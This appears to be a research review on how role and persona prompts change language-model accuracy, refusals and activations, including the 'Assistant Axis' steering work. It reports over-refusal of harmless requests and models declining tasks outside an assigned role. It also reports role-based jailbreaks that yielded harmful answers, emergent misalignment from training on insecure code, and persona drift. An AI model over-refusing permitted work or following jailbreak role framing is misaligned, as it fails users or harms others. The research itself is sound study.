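Running the same prompt more times reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of statistical results for genes and asked for the top 20. Each model gave nearly the same list in all ten runs of a prompt. But between two similarly worded prompts, Gemini 3's lists shared only about three of 20 genes, while GPT-5.2's shared about 17 and Claude Opus 4.5's were identical. Testing Gemini with only one prompt would have made its list look reliable. Some difference between the lists was reasonable, however, because one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect.

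The benefit of additional wordings is easy to calculate. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of a role's score between wordings, and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. With k wordings and r runs of each, the variance of the role's average score is:

σ_w² / k + σ_r² / (k × r)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings (σ_w) and 5 points between runs of the same wording (σ_r). Then 100 runs of a single wording give a standard error of 3.0 points, nearly all of it due to the wording. Splitting the 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard error to 1.1 points.

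Researchers can also use several wordings of each persona to test directly whether the role matters. If it does, two versions of the same persona should produce more similar answers than versions of two different personas. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* reports this comparison, although its 36 personas describe people writing complaints, not the model. Answers for different personas were only 1.1% further apart than answers for two versions of the same persona. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference below 5% as negligible.

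Answers to different wordings of the same question should not be treated as independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, but if the paraphrases of each question always gave the same result, those answers would contain no more information than 100 answers, one per question. Treating them as independent would then give a standard error about a third of the correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to calculate uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

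### Roles that serve as controls

A role prompt adds text, and the added text may change the model's output regardless of its meaning. A control prompt also adds text but leaves out the feature the researcher wants to test.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas, from software developers to political figures, with 30 versions of "helpful assistant" as controls. GPT-4 wrote 29 of the controls. They all describe the same role, so differences among their results should mainly reflect wording. Results varied more across personas than across controls in all seven models and on all five datasets, and the controls mostly scored close to the results without a persona. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's best persona ("asexual person") beat its worst ("person with fascism ideology") by 38.56 points. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best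 and worst personas ranged from 4.58 points for GPT-4 to 20.77 for GPT-3.5.

The gaps exaggerate the typical effect because each one compares two extremes. Even if both groups of prompts varied equally, the largest gap would also be about 30% wider among 162 prompts than among 30. But the difference in variability is too consistent for chance to explain it well.

Wording is harder to rule out. The control versions show how much the answers change when "helpful assistant" is reworded, but that role is close to the model's default. Rewording other roles could change the answers more, and the experiment used only one phrasing for each persona. Results for some near-synonyms suggest that the effect is larger. Gemma-7B refused to answer 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". GPT-4 refused to answer questionnaires about attitudes three times as often as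 a "homosexual person" as it did as a "gay person". The terms in each pair have different connotations, so the gaps aren't purely effects of wording, but they aren't effects of who the persona is either.

The same experiment shows how selection can make expert roles look useful. In three of four subjects, the best expert role did better than no role. In computer science, the best of three technology roles ranked fifth among all prompts, while no role ranked 22nd. But the three roles' average rank was 22.7, so picking one without testing would have given no benefit on average. In law, too, the average expert role ranked below no role. Only psychology had a clear result without selection, because it had a single expert role, which ranked first, while no role ranked third.

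Long role prompts need controls of similar length. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a design that compares five system prompts on scientific questions. One is "You are a helpful assistant." Another states the relevant profession in a sentence. The other three are long documents: a detailed profile of the relevant profession, a profile of a profession from a different field, and a general guide to scientific rigour that mentions no field. The two profiles are almost exactly the same length, so if the relevant one does better, length can't be the reason. If the general guide does as well as the relevant profile, the benefit probably comes from the advice, not the profession.

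*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used a placebo as a control instead of a wrong profession. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a financial agent with one of three personas, and received its role text either only at the start or again at every step. In the placebo condition, regulatory boilerplate of the same length took the place of the repeated role text. With the boilerplate, the agent behaved much as it did without reminders, whereas repeating the role text changed its behaviour about ten times as much as the boilerplate did. The direction of the change depended on the persona, so the changes cancelled out in the combined results, which showed no significant effect of repeating the role text (p = 0.89). The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only five runs per persona, but it is hard to see how length alone could push different personas in opposite directions.

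### Names and favourite colours

A persona based on an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, is a stricter control because it has no bearing on the task. But such details lowered models' performance by up to almost 30 percentage points in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. A developer who compared an expert role with such a prompt might therefore mistake the control's drop in performance for a large gain from the role.

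The figure is a worst case by design. For each model and task, their measure of robustness takes the lowest score among the 12 names or the six colours and subtracts the score without a persona:

robustness = min over irrelevant personas (score with persona − score without)

Even if the names had no effect, the worst of 12 would tend to score lower than no persona, which is the winner's curse in reverse. But chance can't account for a drop of 30 points. Nine models, 27 tasks and 18 irrelevant personas make 4,374 comparisons. If every task had only 200 questions, as the smallest does, the largest chance drop among them would typically be about 18 points.

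The average effect of the names and colours was also negative, but in 3 to 14% of the tasks, depending on the model, even the worst name or colour did significantly better than no persona.

The cause of the worst results is less clear. Software found the answers by matching patterns in the text, so a name could have lowered a model's score by changing how the model phrased its final line, without affecting its reasoning. There was also no control with a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the weather, to show whether the name itself or just the extra line of text affected the models.

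### The model, the task and the answer format

A model's accuracy in a given role also depends on choices that researchers often treat as technicalities. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, using five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ran every persona in 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. For the same persona, accuracy differed between two settings by an average of 1 point in the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 6.6 points in the least steady, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

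How the question was asked caused the most instability, usually followed by how the persona was stated and then by temperature. But two of the four versions of the question asked for an explanation before the answer and two for the answer alone, so part of their effect may come from letting the model reason in writing rather than from the wording.

When Guerra-Solano and Li compared a stable setting with an unstable one, the best and worst personas changed, as one would expect if most personas differ by less than the settings do. Another of their measures can be very low even for a model that is usually right. For each persona, they divided the number of questions the model got right in all 48 settings by the number it got right in at least one. In Llama-3.2-1B, this share was below 0.1%. But a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly in each setting would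 also get fewer than 1% of them right in all 48.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared how much personas and other factors affect false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. They tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, using 16 models, three tasks and nine versions of the prompt. Testing every combination on every text would have taken a lot of computation, so they drew ten random combinations of persona and prompt for each text. This Monte Carlo method balances the factors, so that no persona is paired mainly with prompts that provoke refusals.

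The choice of model had the most influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated persona effects, some of which might be due to other factors.

That conclusion holds for the average over all 16 models, several of which hardly ever refused. A factor's rank also depends on the alternatives the researchers include, and a set with both Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-32B is bound to make the choice of model look important. In some models, personas mattered a great deal. Qwen1.5-32B, for example, refused 17% of the requests to rate offensiveness when the prompt mentioned a persona and none when it didn't. Almost all of these refusals came from prompts that left the form of the answer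 open, where the rate was 52%. The persona and the open format produced refusals together, so the refusals can't be attributed to either one alone.

Many of these prompts also didn't assign a role in the usual sense. In one task, the model had to say how "a Black person" would classify the relation between two sentences. A model may refuse to predict how a racial group would answer but still answer when told "You are a physics expert".

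### What survives the controls

Roles reliably affect the character a model expresses. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in personality scores, whether the model rated itself or an observer rated it. Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. This is strong evidence that models follow such instructions, but personality is the easiest case because the test measures the same traits the persona is supposed to show.

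Ji and colleagues' finding that roles reduce instruction following is also robust, at least for the phrasings they used. With a role, the odds that a model met a given constraint were about an eighth of the odds without one, with or without adjusting for answer length (ratios of 0.127 and 0.124). They point out that the role itself makes answers longer, so length isn't an ordinary nuisance variable to remove. The adjusted ratio shows that the role has an effect beyond length, while the unadjusted ratio reflects what a user would experience.

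Some differences in accuracy recur across models. The "person of atheism belief" persona was among the ten most accurate of 162 on TruthfulQA in all seven models that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance of this for any given persona would be about three in a billion. The persona's high accuracy also makes sense, because some of the questions are about superstitions. The benefits of expertise are real but small. In the regressions of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, each step towards a more specialised expert, say from mathematics to abstract algebra, raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. In most of Guerra-Solano and Li's models, an improvement of that size would be indistinguishable from the differences between settings.

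An effect that survives all these controls may still hold for only one model or one phrasing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this with 57 attributes, such as age or risk tolerance, in seven open-weight models, each before and after post-training. The models chose between answers A and B, and a persona effect was the change in the log odds of A (the log probability of A minus that of B) when one attribute changed.

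Persona effects were fairly predictable within a pair. Multiplying all the effects from before post-training by a single number predicted the effects afterwards with 62 to 79% less squared error than predicting no effect. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task reliably improved the predictions further in only two pairs, by 3.1 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 1.3 for Qwen2.5. Zhou and colleagues fitted these multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting noise in a particular set of questions.

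The detailed patterns rarely carried over to other models. Zhou and colleagues took the separate multipliers from one pair, adjusted their overall strength and applied them to another pair. In 40 of 42 cases, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier. When the prompt was reworded, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested, but changing the examples in the prompt often did little harm. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable". That is slightly too pessimistic about the effects as a whole, because predicting one model's effects directly from another's still removed a median of 47% of the squared error.

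Context can weaken a trait's effect even when the model stays the same. In models before post-training, a trait that Zhou and colleagues inserted into a full description of a person had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had on its own.

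## Proposed explanations of why a role changes behaviour

Some role effects persist under careful controls, yet the same role can help one model and harm another. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A role may select a kind of writer that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. It may work as an instruction and interfere with recalling facts. It may act through incidental features, such as the length of the added text or a particular word. Or its effect may depend on how well the model understands the role. More than one of these explanations could be true, but an experiment could contradict any of them.

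### How prompts came to look mysterious

Complaints that prompts work for no good reason predate most research on roles. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence implies another. They placed each pair of sentences in one of more than 30 templates. Some templates were sensible ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), some asked for a different task, such as judging sentiment, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. When given between 4 and 256 solved examples, the models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with sensible ones.

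The results for misleading templates were mixed, although people often remember this experiment as proof that misleading instructions work as well as good ones. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, a model trained to follow instructions, learned as well with a template asking whether one sentence paraphrased the other as it did with good instructions, but it learned more slowly when the template asked about something unrelated. An older model, ALBERT, showed the opposite pattern. The solved examples also make the experiment weaker evidence about the effect of instructions, because a model can learn the task from them whatever the template says.

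Without examples, only the T0 family did much better than guessing. T0++, its most broadly trained member, did reliably better with sensible templates than with any other kind. But it scored 78% with one template that asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a sensible one. All the sentences were grammatical, so answering the question literally would have meant always saying yes, which would have scored 52.7%.

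In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested three models on school arithmetic problems with 60 hand-written system prompts, built from phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!". They then used software to search for better prompts, with each model writing its own. The highest-scoring prompt, from Llama2-70B, was an instruction to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly, along with an opening for the answer, "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi remarked that an affinity for Star Trek seemed to improve the model's mathematics.

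Their own figures don't support this. With the Star Trek prompt, Llama2-70B scored 66% on the 50 questions used in the search but 52% on 50 others, where it scored 60% with no system prompt. That gap of four questions is well within chance, so the prompt may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The best hand-written prompt scored 68% on the questions for which the researchers had picked it and 44% on the rest. Much of the prompts' apparent benefit was probably the winner's curse, meaning that they were chosen partly because they happened to do well on the questions used to select them.

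Later research has made the effects of role prompts look less arbitrary. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, on 51 to 88% of tasks, the largest Llama and Gemma models tended to be more accurate when the role had more education, as one would expect. The smaller versions and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant trend. Their literature review also suggests why earlier results conflicted. Of 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, 15 tested only OpenAI models, often without saying which, and some had no control without a persona.

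### A role as a choice of writer

Text on the internet comes from physicists, schoolchildren, novelists and many others, and a model can more easily predict how a passage continues if it can infer what kind of person wrote it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat model as producing a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrowing it as the conversation goes on. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies this idea to role prompts. On this view, a role prompt makes the model favour characters suited to the task.

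One can write the idea as a mixture over kinds of writer, w, with c for the prompt:

p(answer | c) = Σ_w p(w | c) × p(answer | c, w)

p(w | c) ∝ p(w) × p(c | w)

The first line averages the answers that different writers would give, weighted by how likely each writer is given the prompt. The second line uses Bayes' rule to calculate that weight, which is proportional to how common the writer is multiplied by how likely the prompt is to come before that writer's text.

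Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, an expert who answers 90% of questions correctly and a beginner who answers 40% correctly. If the model gives each a weight of 0.5, its accuracy is 65%. If the prompt "You are a physics expert" is four times as likely to come before an expert's answer as before a beginner's, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and accuracy rises to 80%.

If post-training has already given the expert a weight of 0.95, accuracy without a role is 87.5%. The same expert role then raises accuracy by only about 2 points, because little weight is left to shift to the expert. An equally strong child role lowers it by about 6 points. This would explain why expert roles mostly made no difference in the Wharton experiment, while several roles that imply ignorance lowered scores.

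Shanahan and colleagues support their picture with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. It therefore hadn't settled on an object at the start, and they argue that it doesn't settle on a single character either. The example shows that the model draws from a distribution, but not that the distribution is organised by kinds of writer, because any model that samples its replies and keeps no hidden record of its choices would behave this way.

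Better evidence comes from training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model learns what kind of character would write the code, since writing it on request does not suggest malice.

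These experiments changed the model's parameters, so they don't prove that a short role prompt works the same way. Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They found that training data and system prompts can both shift a model along the same internal directions for traits such as sycophancy.

If a role selects a writer, the model should show that writer's characteristics together. A model given the role of a child should make a child's mistakes as well as use a child's vocabulary. If it used the vocabulary but made the same mistakes as it does without a role, that would count against the explanation.

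### Prediction or redescription

The writer explanation is easy to apply once a result is known but much harder to use for prediction, because the formula doesn't specify which writers exist or how much a prompt shifts the weight among them. Whatever effect a role has, one can usually imagine a writer who would have produced it. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models represent characters explicitly and offer the idea mainly as a vocabulary for describing behaviour.

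Marks and colleagues claim more than this, and they also discuss behaviour that doesn't look human. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to limits in the model's ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will give a fictional chemist the wrong figure. This explanation is reasonable for each case, but it weakens the theory as a whole, because few observations could refute the theory if human behaviour confirms it and inhuman behaviour is treated as a failed portrayal.

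They also report a result that counts against the simplest version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the model were only imitating a user reporting a coin flip, the Assistant's preferences shouldn't matter. One could explain the result by assuming that post-training favours authors whose stories suit the Assistant, but this extra assumption is made to fit the result.

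The theory does make some predictions that could fail. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model to claim that it doesn't know its system prompt should make it more likely to lie in other situations than training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt. To make equally firm predictions about roles, researchers would first have to specify the writers. They could, for instance, collect real exam answers from children and physicists and use them to predict which questions a model would get wrong in each role. Until someone does this, the writer explanation is useful for generating hypotheses about roles, but its ability to explain known results should count as only weak evidence for it.

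### An instruction that competes with recall

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role triggers the instruction-following that models learn in post-training, which weakens factual recall. This would fit their finding that long roles did more damage than short ones, if more instruction leaves less capacity for recall.

Hu and colleagues don't specify what the two processes compete for. The processes may compete for attention, since any weight a head puts on the role's tokens leaves less for the question. But a model has many heads, and they needn't all attend to the role.

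Their comparison of models gives the theory some support. They ordered the models by how strongly their training emphasised system prompts, and a role tended to reduce accuracy and increase refusals of harmful requests more in models with more of this training. But Llama is at the far end of this order, and its large loss of accuracy looks the most like an artefact of scoring. The effect of the role's position is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In Llama, a role in the system prompt brought more benefit and did less damage than one in the user's message. If obeying the role impaired recall, a role in the system prompt should have done more damage, because the model is most inclined to obey instructions there.

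Two other findings are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Ji and colleagues found that roles made eight models worse at following explicit constraints, whereas a general instruction-following mode should make them better. Perhaps a role interferes more with following other instructions than with recalling facts. Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects before post-training predicted much of the effects after it. They studied choices between two answers, not recall, but their results show that a model can respond to a persona without post-training.

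A direct test would add an instruction of the same length that assigns no role, such as a request for a formal tone. If the explanation is right, this instruction should lower recall about as much as an expert role does, and a model that has had no post-training should lose little or no recall from either. Scoring written answers as well as the probabilities of answer letters would help avoid mistaking a preference for certain letters for a loss of recall.

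### Length, wording and format

A role prompt might also change a model's behaviour through features that have little to do with the role. The added text makes the prompt longer, may contain a word such as "expert" that has its own effect, and can change the form of the answer. If these features explain the whole effect, an irrelevant role with the same features should do as well as a relevant one.

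Hu and colleagues tested two imitations of DeepSeek's R1 and found that every role they tried, whatever its subject, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. Expert roles did no better in their own categories than randomly chosen roles. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to the longer prompt, which they think strengthens the chain of reasoning, but they didn't test this with a long passage that assigns no role.

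In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, names and colours tended to lower accuracy, while specialised expert roles that were about as short tended to raise it. Length alone can't explain this difference. In *FinPersona-Bench*, too, boilerplate had much less effect than role text of the same length.

The field of expertise often made little difference in the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, even when it was an unrelated one such as chess or marine biology. The word "expert" may therefore have an effect whatever field is named. A fair test would compare "You are an expert in chess" with an equally long sentence about chess that assigns no expertise.

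Incidental features probably explain much of the change in accuracy, which is small and irregular. They are a poor explanation for changes in content, such as the different priorities that models adopt when they stand in for pharmacists and clinical investigators.

### How well the model understands the role

*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a role helps only if the model correctly understands the role and its field of knowledge. The study tested six open-weight models on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU's questions. In the Qwen3 family, the benefit grew with model size. On MMLU-Redux, an expert role lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.6% to 75.4% and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.4% to 85.2%. Larger models may understand the roles better, but they also differ from smaller ones in many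 other ways.

Zhuang and colleagues therefore varied the information in the role while keeping the model the same. They took seven subjects in which a role had lowered Qwen3-4B's score and had GPT-5.5 write a simple, a moderate and a rich description of the expert for each. The table shows how much each description changed accuracy compared with using no role. The subjects that gained most from the richer descriptions come first.

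| Subject | Simple role | Moderate role | Rich role | Gain from simple to rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business ethics | −5% | −1% | +2% | 7 points |
| College physics | −7% | −4% | 0% | 7 points |
| Professional accounting | −4% | −1% | +1% | 5 points |
| High school geography | −6% | −3% | −1% | 5 points |
| Anatomy | −9% | −4% | −4% | 5 points |
| Philosophy | −4% | 0% | 0% | 4 points |
| Human aging | −4% | 0% | −3% | 1 point |

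The average loss shrank from 5.6% to 1.9% and then to 0.7%. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' finding that longer roles cause larger losses, although they tested a different model.

The improvement may come from luck or prompt length rather than better understanding. Zhuang and colleagues chose subjects in which the role had done badly, so some of the initial losses were probably bad luck, and almost any new prompt would have tended to do better. The richer descriptions were also longer, and the study did not compare them with an equally long description of the wrong profession. Including subjects in which the simple role had helped would separate luck from understanding, because the gains in those subjects should grow if richer descriptions improve understanding and shrink if the original differences were mostly luck.

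The theory also fits both a rise and a fall in performance, because more information can either improve the model's understanding or add noise. When the rich description did worse than the moderate one in human aging, Zhuang and colleagues attributed this to redundant detail that disturbed the model's judgement. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to measure the model's understanding separately, for example by quizzing it about what each expert knows, and then predict which roles will help.

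Results from roles in other languages count against the theory. The questions stayed in English while the role appeared in one of eight languages. In all four Qwen3 models and on both tests, scores were lowest when the role was in Chinese, which these models were trained on heavily, and higher even in Khmer, which has far less text online. With a Khmer role, Llama3-8B scored 24.9% on MMLU-Redux, about the level of guessing, compared with 53.9% without a role. If the model had simply failed to understand the role, its score should have stayed near 53.9%, so the unfamiliar text probably disrupted its answers in some other way.

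Zhuang and colleagues suggest putting the same role into the prompt in several languages, so that the versions complement one another. On MMLU-Redux, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 75.4% with a single English role to 77.9%. But repeating the role prompt in the best single language tested gave 78.2%, and the two methods were also within 0.3 points of each other in the three larger Qwen3 models. Repetition adds no information about the expert, so the gain looks more like an incidental effect of the prompt's form. On the full MMLU, however, mixing languages beat repetition by 2 to 3 points in the Qwen3 models. The experiment did not test repeating the prompt without a role, so much of the benefit from either method might not depend on roles.

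Zhuang and colleagues also found that a role caused large swings in how uncertain the model was about the next token in the later layers of Qwen3-4B and 8B, but almost none in the 14B model. They interpret the swings as confusion about the role, though they describe their evidence as consistent with the hypothesis, not as direct proof. The pattern would also appear if smaller models were less stable after any change to the prompt.

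### Three awkward results

The young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on hard science questions, which is a problem for every explanation. If the model imitates a child writer, it should get more questions wrong. If the instruction competes with recall, the score should also fall. Extra length could raise the score, but expert roles also added text and didn't reliably help. Zhuang and colleagues' theory is about experts, and a model that understood the child role well would presumably play it well and do worse. One could speculate that the model explains things more simply as a child and so makes fewer slips, but the result may be a fluke. Someone should repeat the test with several child roles before anyone builds a theory on it.

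Refusals by mismatched experts fit the writer explanation much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined questions outside its assigned field, and Claude Opus 4.8 objected to writing code when assigned the role of a librarian. The models cited a lack of relevant expertise, so length can't be the cause. Obedience to an instruction would explain the refusals nearly as well if the model treats the role as a limit on what it may do. Models without post-training should also produce such refusals if they come from imitating writers, but not if they come from learned obedience. Neither explanation accounts, without further assumptions, for why GPT-5.5 wrote the code in the same librarian role.

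Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of opposite effects in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*. They asked eight models 296 multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. They then repeated the questions with ten personas, which combined five kinds of people, including a professor and a teenage boy, with two Igbo states. All ten personas raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B by 8.1 to 12.8 points but lowered that of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model specialised in African languages, by roughly 5 to 6 points. In three other models, no persona made a significant difference.

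If each persona selected a different writer, the professor and the teenage boy should have produced clearly different scores. But in LLaMA 3.1 8B, the best and worst personas differed by only 4.7 points, less than the smallest gain, so most of the effect came from something the personas had in common. That could be an incidental feature such as extra text, or it could be the Igbo background that all ten shared, which would fit the writer explanation.

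Competition between instructions and recall would explain AfriqueQwen's losses but not LLaMA's gains. If the effect depends on how well a model understands the persona, the losses are surprising, because a model trained on African data should be among the best at understanding an Igbo persona. Uzor and colleagues suggest that personas made LLaMA answer more carefully and that AfriqueQwen's training suited direct questions, but they tested neither idea. Testing an equally long sentence with no persona, and a persona from an unrelated place, would show whether the scores changed because of the extra text, the Igbo background or the use of any persona at all.

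## How assigned roles appear in a model's activations

The competing explanations of role prompts imply different things about a model's activations. For instance, if a role selects a kind of writer, each kind of writer should have its own pattern of activations, and those patterns should exist before post-training. Researchers can look for them in open-weight models, whose activations anyone can record and change.

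### Extracting a role vector

To extract a role vector, researchers put the same questions to a model with and without the role prompt, record the residual stream at one layer while it answers, and subtract the average without the role from the average with it. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

| | With a physicist role | Without a role | Difference |
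|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 7) | (1, 2) | (3, 5) |
| Question 2 | (6, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Average | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |

The two questions produce different activations because they are about different things. Both columns contain the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of that difference and leaves the average shift, (3, 4).

To compare two roles, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

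cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Suppose a chemist role gives the vector (4, 3) and a pirate role gives (−4, 3). Both have a length of 5, like the physicist's vector, (3, 4). The dot product of the physicist and chemist vectors is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For the physicist and the pirate, the dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

Leaving out the subtraction can make any two roles look alike. Suppose all fluent English answers have something in common that adds 100 to both numbers. The physicist's average is then (105, 105) and the pirate's is (98, 104), so their cosine similarity is above 0.999.

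A role vector includes everything that changes along with the role. If a model uses more equations when it plays a physicist, the physicist vector partly represents equations. The vector may also represent the presence of an added instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a variant that helps with this second problem by comparing two prompts that both contain an instruction, one that brings out a trait, such as evil, and one that suppresses it.

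### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped roles in the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and hives, and wrote five system prompts for each. They combined every prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

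A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that did not play the role. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, treating full and partial role play separately, so some roles have two averages. They call these averages role vectors, although they had not yet subtracted anything from them.

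Next, they subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Four of these directions accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was within 3% of the full range from the evaluator end, while on the next nine components it was far from both ends. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the other models' third.

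The first component depends on the roles in the list. A list of 275 professions, without roles such as ghost or bard, might well have produced a different first component. The result also did not recur in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, where the default assistant was not at either end of the first component.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the direction they wanted without relying on principal components:

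Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of all fully played roles

The default assistant answered the same 240 questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". Subtracting one average from another will give an axis of this kind in any model, so its existence doesn't show that it matters. In the middle layer of the three models, the axis has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with the first component, so it is close to the main way in which the roles differ. Steering provides stronger evidence that the axis matters.

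### What steering along the axis changes

Lu and colleagues assigned models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models typically accepted the role but still identified themselves as AI. For example, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when told that it was a debugger. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When they pushed harder, it called itself C-17 and prayed to a god of code.

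The same push had somewhat different effects in each model. Qwen tended to invent human lives for itself, Gemma more often adopted non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. The axis therefore controls how far a model moves from its default identity, but doesn't alone determine which character replaces it.

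Role-based jailbreaks assign the model a character who would be willing to help with something harmful. In 1,100 attempts per model, they produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a role. When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the assistant, the share of harmful answers fell substantially. The models mostly still answered, but with harmless advice. For example, an eco-extremist character suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

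### The axis before post-training

Two experiments suggest that the axis draws on distinctions that models learn in pretraining. In the first, Lu and colleagues took answers that the post-trained Gemma model had written in various roles and ran them through the base model, which has had no post-training. The first three principal components of the base model's activations closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

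They also report that each role's vectors in the two versions had a similarity above 0.99. This is weak evidence if they compared the averages before subtracting the mean, because even unrelated roles might then score nearly as high, as the physicist and the pirate do in the example above. The match between components is better evidence, but both versions read identical text, so it shows that the pretrained model distinguishes passages by different speakers, not that a role prompt alone would make the model write like them.

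In the second experiment, the researchers steered the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis found in the finished models and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Their completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned friendliness and helpfulness more often. These models had not yet been trained to be AI assistants, so the direction must already have represented something connected with helpful people.

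This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training refines a character learned in pretraining. Neither experiment measured whether answers were correct, so neither shows that an expert role makes the model use an expert's knowledge.

### Drift during emotional conversations

The default assistant is itself a persona, and a model can move away from it without any role prompt. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in coding conversations, and mostly did in writing conversations too. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them to reflect on their own consciousness.

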